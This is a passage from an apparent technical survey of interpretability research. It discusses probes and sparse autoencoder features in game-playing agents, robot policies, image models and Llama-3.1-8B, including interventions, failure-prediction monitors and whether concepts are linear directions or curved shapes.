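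A model can also rely only partly on what a probe reads. From about the middle of the game, the full model often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has a second, simpler method for finding legal moves when the board is nearly full. Editing the model's internal representation of the board still reduced errors in this part of the game, from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model does not seem to rely on the second method alone.

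### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by reinforcement learning, playing against itself without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) investigated whether its network had nevertheless learned human chess concepts. They took concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. They trained linear probes on positions from human games, at every layer and at many points during training. An L1 penalty limited how many of a layer's 16,384 numbers each probe could use. They also trained the same probes on the raw board and on random targets as controls.

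The problem with black and white could not arise here, because AlphaZero's designers wrote the input from the current player's side, a convention Othello-GPT had to learn. They listed pieces as the player's own or the opponent's, and turned the board around when Black was to move.

Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's layers than from the board. Once training was well under way, probes explained over 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score from the tenth of the 20 layers. Predictions of whether the opponent threatened checkmate kept improving through the network, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead before AlphaZero's search begins. Other concepts, such as the difference in material, peaked at an early layer and then faded, so a researcher who probed only the last layer would have missed them. McGrath and colleagues think that later layers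 use these concepts and then discard them, or store them nonlinearly.

Some of the failures probably came from the probes. Suppose the network records a threat to a queen at whichever square the queen occupies. A probe that can use only a few activations will detect the threat on the squares where it occurs most often and miss it elsewhere. The probes did especially badly on concepts involving pawns, perhaps because there are more pawns than any other kind of piece.

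Other errors came from the labels, which were Stockfish's scores. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's output was furthest from Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search, so its score may not account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's network has to evaluate the position without that search, so Stockfish's score may be the wrong concept to probe for in it.

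McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. It is difficult to change one chess concept on the board without changing others. For instance, moving a pinned queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Editing the activations avoids this problem but may push the network into states unlike any that occurred in training.

Later work on AlphaZero tried to avoid choosing the concepts in advance. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracts directions without labels, keeps those that can be taught to another AI agent, and uses puzzles to test them on four top grandmasters. This reduces the risk of imposing human categories, but it still assumes that each concept is a direction.

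### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets around a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and good play requires planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure. The agent has three recurrent layers and updates them three times before every move; each update is called a tick. Every layer holds 32 numbers for each square of the 8 × 8 board, so its activations stay tied to places on the board, unlike those in the late layers of a vision transformer.

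They probed for two concepts at each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

Both concern the future, so Bush and colleagues could label a game only after it had ended. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000. A linear probe that saw only the 32 numbers at one square far outperformed the same kind of probe on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, which means the agent stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

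When the probes' predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. To see how these routes develop, Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The predictions became more accurate over these ticks, meaning that the arrows came closer to what the agent later did. This result alone doesn't show that the plan got better.

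Stronger evidence comes from levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but three moves of standing still when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this if the agent works backwards from the far end, a little further with each tick. In individual examples, the arrows also grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, and change course when a route turns out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues built these levels by hand to make such patterns visible, so we can't tell from them how typical the patterns are.

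For the interventions, they built levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. They added the probe's "never" direction to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so damaging the agent would not have counted. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type. The random directions had about the same length as the trained ones.

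| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely between the five random probes, with a standard deviation as high as 38 percentage points. Apparently, many kinds of disturbance on the short route can turn the agent away from it. The evidence that the agent acts on what the probes read is therefore weakest for boxes in the first layer and strongest for boxes in the last, but it is good overall.

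It is also a favourable case for the method because the network's layers have the same shape as the board and the natural concepts apply to individual squares. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in an agent with a different architecture and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether agents in general learn to plan.

### Removing features from robot policies

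A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Testing an intervention on such a policy requires a rollout, which is a complete attempt at a task in which each action changes the next camera image.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* studies two of these policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The researchers collected activations for their SAEs from 50 rollouts per task. They then ran each policy with the activations at one layer replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. At OpenVLA's layer 16, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, but the policy's success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA kept some of its ability only at layer 31, the closest to the output, where it succeeded 35% of the time. π0.5's success rate stayed above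 95% at every layer they tested.

The researchers attribute the difference to how the policies produce actions. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can select the wrong value, and errors accumulate over a rollout. Failed runs usually ended with the arm hardly moving, which left the camera image unchanged and the policy stuck. π0.5 produces continuous movements and tolerates small errors better. Variance explained can therefore be a poor measure of whether an SAE has kept the information the policy needs.

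To find features that matter, the researchers first located events in the arm's path by finding the fewest points that could reproduce the path when joined by straight lines. They grouped these points by camera image, robot state and timing, then ranked each feature by whether its strength spiked or stepped up or down at recurring events. They also tried ranking features by average strength and picking them at random. They then set one feature at a time to zero, keeping the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and measured the success rate.

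| Policy and location | No edit | Event-ranked | Highest average strength | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language part, four layers | about 97% | 94–96% | 94–97% | about 96% |
| π0.5, action part, four layers | 96.4% | 0–15% | 0–0.2% | 73–96% |

In OpenVLA, removing the features that change at events has more effect than removing the features that are strongest on average. The size of the edit can't explain this, because removing a stronger feature changes the activation more. In the action part of π0.5, removing almost any highly ranked feature stops the robot from completing the task, and the size of the edit may well be part of the reason. The researchers conclude that this part of the policy is broadly sensitive, not that its features stand for particular events. No single feature matters much in the vision-language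 part, although several together might.

Success rates also don't show changes in how the robot moves. In two bowl-placing tasks, the researchers strengthened single features in the action part of π0.5 by 50%. The robot lifted the bowl 6.1 cm higher on average with one feature strengthened and 7.2 cm higher with another, and all 50 attempts succeeded. The first feature came from the random sample, so finding it did not require the ranking. On a real arm that had to approach red or yellow poker chips, weakening features in the last layer tested moved the arm further from the requested colour, but the researchers could not reliably control which colour it approached.

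### Predicting failure

If a policy's activations show that an attempt is going wrong, a monitor could stop the robot in time. Two 2026 studies trained such monitors on SAE features and compared them with monitors trained on raw activations.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten longer LIBERO tasks, and 51.6% of the runs succeeded. A linear classifier predicted the outcome from the average activation over the last 40 steps. They also estimated when each failing run could no longer be recovered, by restoring saved simulator states and rerunning the policy four times from each. This let them check whether a warning came before that point.

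Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used only features they could name. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, some about the present ("bowl grasped") and some about the next action ("gripper closing next"). They named a feature after a concept if the concept was true nearly every time the feature fired, and kept the name only if it held on new runs with a precision of at least 90%. They tested OpenVLA on three groups of ten LIBERO tasks with 20 starting states each. They also tested π0.5 in simulation and on a real arm, and LingBot-VLA on 200 runs of two tasks.

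The scores below are the probability that a monitor rates a failing case as riskier than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Test | SAE features | Raw activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rogers and colleagues, OpenVLA, all steps | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| The same, before the point of no return | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, OpenVLA, three task groups | 1.00, 0.89, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.91, 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA, two tasks | 0.58, 0.72 | 0.60, 0.63 |
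| π0.5, simulation | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| π0.5, real arm, two tasks | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.74, 0.61 |

The two kinds of monitor perform about equally well, which means the SAE has lost little of the information that predicts failure. Their confidence intervals before the point of no return overlap heavily, and on the real robot arm they include chance performance. The alarms are not yet accurate enough to be useful. When Rogers and colleagues set the threshold low enough to catch 88% of failures in time, 64% of successful runs also set off an alarm. At a stricter threshold, false alarms fell to 14%, but the monitor caught only 33% of failures in time.

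The main advantage of SAE features would have to be that they help explain failures. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write a short diagnosis from the record of named features. The model identified the correct type for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about as many as a mechanical rule applied to the same record. They blame the list of concepts, which does not cover every stage at which a task can fail.

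Features can predict failure even if the policy doesn't use them, so Ahmed and colleagues also held single features at a high value while the policy ran in simulation. For 12 of 14 motion concepts in OpenVLA, this made the arm move in the named direction on at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. Random directions in activation space had little effect.

In π0.5, strengthening a feature that fires when the arm is about to move along +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal for directions from supervised probes, so it is not an artifact of the SAE. The concept is decodable and the feature affects the movement, but the effect is the opposite of what the feature's label suggests. This may be because π0.5 builds up each movement through repeated corrections. If the feature represents how far the current draft of the movement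 already goes along +x, strengthening it would lead the policy to correct in the opposite direction.

### Concepts or memorised phases

Robot tasks follow a routine in which the arm approaches an object, grasps it, carries it and lets go. A feature that fires just before the gripper closes might represent the decision to close, the nearness of the object, or only that a third of the run has passed. It might also fire only in one memorised scene.

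According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann and colleagues (2026) concluded that most SAE features in these policies are memorised, firing in only a few episodes or scenes. Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 on OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues object that the earlier study averaged activations over all positions before training the SAE, and had people name features from the episodes where those features fired. The SAE that Ahmed and colleagues trained encodes each position separately, and some of its feature names held on a task absent from its training data. Neurons, random directions, shuffled labels and an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced no names that held.

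The two results are largely compatible, because Swann and colleagues estimated the share of all features that are general, while Ahmed and colleagues showed that some general features exist. Ahmed and colleagues' OpenVLA dictionary has 16,384 features, four times the number of dimensions in the layer. Even if only one in 200 were general, there would be about 80, enough to cover a short list of concepts several times over.

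The features that Rogers and colleagues link to success and failure look more like markers of a task or a phase. For each feature, they counted the successes among the 30 runs in which it was strongest. Three of the four features most associated with failure had one success each, and their 30 runs all came from one task, putting two moka pots on a stove. OpenVLA succeeds at this task only 12% of the time. A feature that only recognised the task would be expected to have three or four successes in 30 runs, and the most extreme of 2,048 features could easily have fewer by chance. Two of the features most associated with success come from the task with the highest success rate, 80%.

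The fourth failure feature, number 480, is harder to dismiss, with 29 failures in 30 runs across four tasks. In the moka pot tasks, it rises when the gripper reaches a pot and gets stuck. In another task, it fires when the robot holds a mug near an open microwave, so its meaning seems to depend on the task. Rogers and colleagues call such features markers of an outcome rather than causes, and did not intervene on them.

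Failed attempts can separate a concept from its phase, because the arm may go through the motions of a grasp without holding anything. On the real arm, Ahmed and colleagues found that features named for holding a pot lid fired briefly in attempts that never grasped it. The features may track the phase rather than the lid, or the policy may have wrongly registered a grasp, which is the kind of error their method is meant to expose. Feature activations alone can't distinguish these explanations, but editing the lid out of the camera image while the arm continues as before would help.

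### When the training loss already contains the behaviour

An SAE can be trained to find features that matter for behaviour. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The game gives the agent nine objects to place in four buckets. One of two hidden rules decides which bucket accepts each shape. No shape goes in the same bucket under both rules, so the first move reveals which rule applies. The agent is a small transformer trained first on scripted games and then by reinforcement learning. Its first move often follows one particular rule, and it switches to the other if the game rejects that move.

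The SAE's loss has three parts:

loss = ‖ĥ − h‖² + β(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ) + 0.1 ‖Gz − ℓ‖²

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and L1 penalty. In the third, ℓ contains the agent's scores for its possible actions, and G is a linear map that predicts them from the feature strengths z. This term is larger when the SAE discards information about the next action, even if discarding it hardly affects the reconstruction.

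Tan and colleagues then searched for features that match the chosen bucket and the shape of the chosen object. They selected every feature that was right at least 80% of the time. When the concept was present, at least one of these features fired 100% of the time for buckets and 79% for shapes. But the third term trains the features to predict the agent's action, which includes the bucket, and under each rule the shape determines the bucket. Finding these concepts is therefore weak evidence that the agent's activations separate them naturally. The same SAE trained without the third term would be a useful comparison, but Tan and colleagues report results only with it.

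The perfect score for buckets is also partly due to combining features, since a large enough group will catch every case. When any of the features selected for a bucket fired, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51% of the time. Each feature by itself was right at least 80% of the time, but different features made different mistakes, which added up when the features were combined.

Some individual features match the agent's strategy. One fires at the start of a game when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1, a move that is right under only one of the two rules and succeeds about half the time. This feature is more specific than one for a bucket or a shape, but it still describes an action, and the loss rewarded the SAE for keeping information about actions. Tan and colleagues reported no interventions, so it is unknown whether changing this feature would make the agent try the other rule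 first.

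## Whether concepts are straight directions: evidence from vision models

Most of the interventions on game-playing agents and robots added a fixed direction to an activation or strengthened a feature that has one. This treats a concept as a straight direction, with more of the concept present the further an activation lies along it. That suits some visual properties, such as blur, which a photograph can have more or less of. It doesn't suit orientation, because a line tilted at 170 degrees does not have more orientation than one tilted at 10 degrees, and the two look almost alike.

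A concept could have at least four shapes in activation space:

- a direction, along which a single number varies, such as the amount of blur;
- a subspace, which is flat but needs several numbers, such as the position of a patch from left to right and from top to bottom;
- a manifold, which is curved, such as the circle of possible orientations (the circle lies in a plane, but no orientation corresponds to the middle of that plane);
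- a bounded region, such as a triangle with a typical rabbit, a typical cat and a typical fox at its corners, where points inside are mixtures and nothing beyond the rabbit corner is more of a rabbit.

A linear probe can read some curved representations, such as a circle, by recovering its two coordinates, the sine and cosine of the angle. Whether that counts as a linear representation depends on the definition, as it did with squared distance. The distinction between curves and straight directions matters more in practice for an SAE, because each feature has only one direction and one strength.

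Depth, the distance from the camera, seems to occupy a subspace. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, trained linear probes to predict depth from four layers of an image model at once. They ranked the directions each probe relied on, removed everything in the activations outside the top k, and ran the same probe again. With all 4,096 dimensions, the probe on DINOv2 got 92% of depths right to within about 25%, and it needed at least 64 directions to come close to that. On MAE, a model that learned by filling in hidden patches, the full probe reached only 60%, and 32 directions recovered 98% of that accuracy. A decoder that could combine patches reached 70%, so MAE seems to store part of its depth information nonlinearly or spread across patches.

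Random sets of k directions predicted depth very poorly, and so did the directions left after removing the top k. The second result was almost inevitable, because the frozen probe had given those directions little weight. Training a new probe on the remaining directions would show whether DINOv2 also stores depth in them.

### Tiling a circle

Suppose that a concept's activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. An SAE has n directions, evenly spaced around the same circle, and uses one of them for each point. For a point at angle φ from the nearest direction, the best strength is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin² φ. No point is further than π/n from a direction, and averaging over that range gives

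mean squared error = 1/2 − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)

| Features on the circle | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean squared error | 0.18 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.003 |

Each doubling of the number of features cuts the error to roughly a quarter, and adding more always helps. The SAE therefore covers the circle with many features that each respond to a narrow range of angles, which researchers call tiling. It does this even though two coordinates describe every point on the circle exactly.

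An SAE could come close to that solution. Its strengths cannot be negative, so it would need four directions (up, down, left and right), with two active at a time, to reconstruct the circle with zero error. A limit of one active feature rules this out. An L1 penalty discourages it, because the two strengths add up to 1.27 on average, while on a finely tiled circle the total is only about 1. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs with an L1 penalty on such a circle. The SAEs tiled it, and adding features kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens.

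Tiling can leave other concepts without features. If the circle is present in half of all inputs, going from 16 to 32 features on it lowers the average squared error by about 0.005, or 0.0003 per added feature. Using a feature for a separate yes-or-no concept of strength 1 that occurs in one input in 10,000 would lower the error by only 0.0001. Training for low error therefore favours the finer tiling, and the rare concept gets no feature.

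Michaud and colleagues generalise this into a model of how an SAE divides its dictionary among concepts. The i-th most common concept has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a concept with n features falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to dictionary size N. If β is smaller, that number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). In a simulation with α at 0.5, where only the most common concept was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million features found 3 million concepts.

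A circle is a mild case by this measure, because its error falls with β = 2. Covering manifolds with more dimensions takes many more features. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of roughly 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. Real concepts vary in strength, and when they let the radius vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling and settled on about two features per dimension, as in the four-direction solution. Adding more features gave almost no further benefit. This happened with both ReLU SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, which set strengths below a learned threshold to zero and leave the rest unchanged.

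This may be because both designs compare a dot product with a fixed cutoff. A cutoff of 0.45 admits points within 26 degrees of the direction at radius 0.5, but within 77 degrees at radius 2, so no cutoff selects the same narrow range of angles at every radius. A TopK SAE compares features with one another, and apart from the effect of its offsets, their ranking does not depend on the radius. The reassuring result may therefore not extend to TopK.

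Tiling should produce many directions that point almost the same way as their nearest neighbours. Michaud and colleagues found that a meaningful fraction did in an SAE with 7,680 features for InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. But the SAE may instead have learned duplicates, which the L1 penalty barely discourages. SAEs for Google's language model Gemma 2 had few such pairs.

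### InceptionV1's curve detectors

InceptionV1 also provides the best-studied real example. In 2020 Cammarata and colleagues described a family of its neurons that respond to curves, each over a limited range of orientations. Together they cover the full 360 degrees, with some gaps. Other neurons responded to curves in two very different orientations, which looked like a sign of superposition.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the network's early layers and tested the features on artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some features matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations that no neuron responded to. One double-curve neuron split mainly into three features: two for single curves and one that still responded to both. In SAEs with a stronger L1 penalty, the double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve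 ones stronger, which suggests that the SAE had failed to separate the two curves fully. Gorton presented these as early examples and did not measure how typical they were.

The circle calculation suggests that the SAE may have created the extra detectors itself, because an SAE with spare features will add detectors between the existing ones. At the time, they looked like hidden parts of the network that the SAE had revealed.

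In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) analysed the same curves with a block-sparse featurizer, which replaces the single directions of an SAE with blocks of several directions. For each activation, it computes one number per direction, which may be negative, then keeps the k blocks whose numbers are largest taken together and sets the other blocks to zero. The length of the vector formed by a block's numbers measures how strongly the concept is present, and the individual numbers show which version of the concept it is. With one direction per block, the method reduces to an SAE whose strengths can be positive or negative.

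One block of 16 directions stayed active at every orientation and traced a closed loop as a test curve turned through 360 degrees. The loop is more complicated than a circle. One component, with 59% of the variance, goes around once per turn of the curve, a second (18%) goes around twice, and a third (12%) goes around three times. The second component has the same value at orientations 180 degrees apart, which would explain why some neurons in the family respond to both.

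A block with 16 dimensions might show some variation at every frequency by chance. As a null baseline, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues fed the same block a pure circle plus random noise of matching size. The second and third components each explained 0.04% of the variance in this test, so noise cannot account for them.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve features are an artifact of the SAE, not a property of the network. This is convincing for the extra SAE features, but the network's own neurons also divide up the orientations. A row of neurons that each respond to a narrow range of orientations would also produce the second and third components, because a narrow response peak cannot be built from one slow wave. The loop and the row of neurons therefore describe the same activations, and the loop is the shorter description. To test whether the network uses the loop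 as a unit, researchers could move an activation around it and check whether later layers respond as if the curve had turned.

### Blocks in larger image models

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues tested their method by adding up points from known circles, spheres and other shapes, then trying to recover each shape's contribution from the sum. Their blocks explained 93–97% of the variance in a contribution, compared with about 53% for the matching feature of a TopK SAE. They generated the data using the same assumption that underlies the blocks, so the test shows that the method works when that assumption is true.

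Nobody knows the true shapes of the concepts in DINOv3, and blocks with more directions always reconstruct better. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues therefore compared methods by description length. This is the number of bits needed to record which blocks are active, the values within them, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Most of the saving comes from recording which blocks are active. Specifying 8 of 8,192 blocks takes 89 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same 24 active values uses 24 of 24,576 directions, and specifying those takes 271 bits.

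When the directions within a block had to be perpendicular, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest description. Without that requirement, the best block size was one to three, so single directions did best in some settings. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues note that the differences near the optimum are small and trust only the general trend.

They also report that the average concept in DINOv3 has about three dimensions, because blocks with room for 16 seemed to use only two to four. That figure is the stable rank, which is the total variation divided by the variation along the strongest direction. By another standard measure, the effective rank, the same blocks used about ten dimensions. The blocks have more than one dimension by either measure, but the figure of three depends on using the stable rank.

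Two of the blocks follow the lighting of a scene. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving an artificial sun, then searched for blocks that changed with it in the same way for every object. One followed the amount of sunlight on the object and the other the amount of cast shadow. Because the renderer sets the lighting, the true brightness is known, and the first block's length matched it at every height of the sun. This is good evidence that DINOv3 represents brightness separately from the object. It is weaker evidence that the model uses blocks rather than single directions, because length is a single number that one direction might also have provided.

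The team also intervened on SDXL, an image generator. They set the numbers in a block for pretzels to values that occur in real activations, and the generated pretzels changed with the position in the block. In similar tests with hats, men and coffee, nearby positions gave similar pictures. The only evidence is the pictures, with no score or comparison with SAE features.

### Signs of other shapes in DINOv2

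An SAE with ordinary directions can also provide evidence about the assumptions behind it. Fel and colleagues looked for such evidence in their 32,000-feature SAE for DINOv2. They required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which they approximated with 128,000 cluster centres. This constraint makes the dictionary more consistent between training runs.

Fel and colleagues first measured which features matter for different tasks, by combining each feature's average strength with the weight that a linear probe for the task gives to its direction. Classifying objects drew on a wide range of features. The top 50 features for dividing a picture into parts all fired along the edges of objects. Features for depth formed three groups, which responded to perspective lines, to shadows and to changes in the fineness of texture. To separate these groups, they removed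 one kind of cue at a time from the pictures.

For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features was an "Elsewhere" feature. It fires on most of the picture except the animal, and it stops firing when the researchers mask the animal. A heat map of such a feature would wrongly suggest that the model recognises rabbits by their background. These features are not evidence about whether concepts are straight directions, because an "Elsewhere" feature can itself be a straight direction.

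Hundreds of features fire only on the registers, and just one fires only on the class token. Fel and colleagues describe the register features as properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting, lens effects and artistic style. Varma and colleagues used captions that pointed to objects instead, but these captions described single patches, so they could not easily reveal a property of the whole picture.

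Four other findings do bear on the linear representation hypothesis:

- Three features fire across the whole dataset instead of rarely. They encode whether a patch is at the left, right or bottom of the picture.
- Some features come in opposed pairs, with directions that are almost exact opposites. Examples are white and black shirts, and vertical and horizontal lines.
- The directions are less close to perpendicular than random ones. Most pairs overlap little, but a minority form tight clusters, and the dictionary as a whole is concentrated in fewer dimensions than a random one.
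- Within one picture, the patches' activations form a smooth, low-dimensional sheet. The sheet remains when Fel and colleagues remove the information about position.

Only three of the 32,000 features are dense, so they are a clear but small exception to sparsity. The SAE could hardly have found many more, because the researchers had set the average number of active features to 8.

The opposed pairs conflict with a nearly perpendicular dictionary, but they are consistent with concepts being lines. If shirts vary along one line from black to white, an SAE whose feature strengths cannot be negative needs a separate feature for each end.

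The overlap between directions may come partly from the method. All directions are averages of real activations, so they share whatever the activations have in common, and a comparison with random directions doesn't account for this. Fel and colleagues suggest that the SAE may also place more directions where the activations vary most. A fairer null baseline would be the same SAE trained on artificial activations with the same overall spread but no concepts. The smooth sheet is better evidence that DINOv2's activations have structure beyond a list of sparse directions, because it does not depend on the SAE.

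### The Minkowski hypothesis

Fel and colleagues propose that this structure consists of bounded regions. Under their Minkowski representation hypothesis, each region has its own group of corner points, called archetypes. The region contains every weighted average of its archetypes in which none of the weights is negative and the weights add up to 1. Three archetypes, for example, can form a triangle. An activation is the sum of one point from each of a few regions. A patch of rabbit fur might combine a point near "rabbit" among the animals, a point near "brown" among the colours and a point near "fluffy" among the textures. The hypothesis is named after the Minkowski sum, the set of all points obtained by taking one point from each of several shapes and adding them.

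Attention works in a similar way. For each position, an attention head computes positive weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average vectors called values, one from each position. The layer then adds its heads' outputs. Suppose one head has the values (0, 0) and (1, 0), and another has (0, 0) and (0, 1). The first head can produce any point on a horizontal line segment and the second any point on a vertical one, so their sum can be any point in a square.

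This argument gives only limited support for fixed archetypes. It applies to every transformer, including an untrained one. The values also change from picture to picture, which moves the corners of the regions, but an archetype such as "rabbit" would have to stay in place. Each layer also adds the heads' output to the previous activation and then applies a nonlinear step, which may not preserve the regions. DINOv2's training is a better reason to expect fixed archetypes, because it repeatedly compared the model's output with two sets of 128,000 learned prototypes.

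Fel and colleagues offer three observations from DINOv2 in support, which they call preliminary:

- The straight line between two activations soon leaves the region where real activations lie, while a path through neighbouring activations stays close to them.
- About ten archetypes per picture are enough to rebuild its patches as accurately as the SAE does.
- Archetypes tend to be active together in groups.

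The first observation is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the hypothesis, because a sum of regions like these is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The hypothesis fits the observation only if different activations draw on different groups of archetypes, or if real activations fill only a thin part of the region. The hypothesis allows this, but activations on any curved manifold would produce the same observation.

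The comparison with the SAE is uneven because the archetypes are fitted to a single picture, while the SAE's dictionary has to cover every picture. One picture's patches already lie close to a low-dimensional surface, so ten ordinary directions fitted to that picture might do as well as the archetypes. Sorting almost any similarity table by cluster produces visible blocks, so the result about groups also needs a null baseline.

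The evidence therefore counts against a strictly sparse, nearly perpendicular dictionary more than it favours archetypes. A more distinctive prediction is that, if a concept is a corner rather than an endless line, steering towards it should have the greatest effect when the activation reaches that corner. Fel and colleagues cite experiments on language models in which steering stops helping or backfires when researchers push too far. Any large enough push can have that effect, so the test would have to show that the maximum lies at the archetype.

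Even if the hypothesis is true, activations from one layer may not reveal the groups. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments, but also of two triangles that point in opposite directions, so nobody can tell from the hexagon alone which shapes produced it. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to identify the groups.

### The shape that each SAE assumes

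The SAE in the DINOv2 study returned directions because it could only return directions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to the differences between SAE designs. The paper examines the set of activations on which a feature fires. For a feature to fire on one concept and nothing else, this set must have the same shape as the concept.

A feature in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE fires on every input on one side of a flat boundary, so these designs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others. A TopK feature fires where its activation is among the k largest, and these inputs form a set of cones that spread out from the origin. TopK therefore assumes that concepts differ in angle. Because it keeps a fixed number of features active, it also assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

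Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters near the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features detected a cluster far from the origin perfectly (an F1 score of 1) but scored at most 0.5 on one near it. In a second test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other designs used more features for clusters with more dimensions.

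They then built SpaDE, an SAE that makes neither assumption. It measures the distance from an activation to each of a set of learned prototypes and turns the distances into strengths that are mostly zero and add up to 1. A feature therefore fires near its prototype, and the region where it fires can be closed on all sides. SpaDE detected both clusters in the first test perfectly.

In a test with 200 features on DINOv2 activations for ten image classes, SpaDE's best features also matched the classes more closely than those of the other designs. The match was perfect for four classes, including tench and French horn. But these classes are mutually exclusive, which suits SpaDE because its feature strengths must add up to 1, making it close to a clustering method. Hindupur and colleagues say that they studied only exclusive concepts, and they do not present SpaDE as the best design for every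 case.

Real image patches usually combine several concepts, such as fur, shadow and a position in the picture. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues argue that SpaDE and similar methods treat such a combination as a single region instead of separating its parts. On artificial data made by summing contributions, a related method that assigns each activation to one region explained only 38% of the variance of a contribution. Each team's method does best on data built to its own assumption, so these tests cannot show which assumption fits a real model.

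### Circles and curves in language models

Concepts also lie on curves in language models. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B sentences that differed mainly in one word or number, such as a day, a year, a colour or a temperature. The activations for the days of the week formed a loop. Those for colours formed a bowl, with hue varying around it and lightness varying along another dimension. Moving an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the arrangement affects the output.

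Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In global capture, a small fixed group of features spans the space that contains the manifold and is active at every point. The four-direction solution for the circle comes close to this, but only two of its features are active at once. In local capture, or tiling, different features cover different parts of the manifold. They call the result shattering if the parts hardly overlap, and dilution if many features overlap and no small group is enough to capture the manifold.

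They trained TopK SAEs on artificial sums of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Global capture worked best with about four active features, while fewer shattered the shapes and more diluted them. The number of active features, usually chosen for reconstruction, can therefore determine whether a manifold is visible in the dictionary.

In Llama-3.1-8B, none of five SAE designs captured the manifolds globally. As Bhalla and colleagues added features, the explained share of a manifold's variance kept rising well after the features outnumbered the manifold's dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. On the manifold of years, some features fired only for years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade. Someone looking at only one of these features would not see that it belongs to a continuous scale of time.

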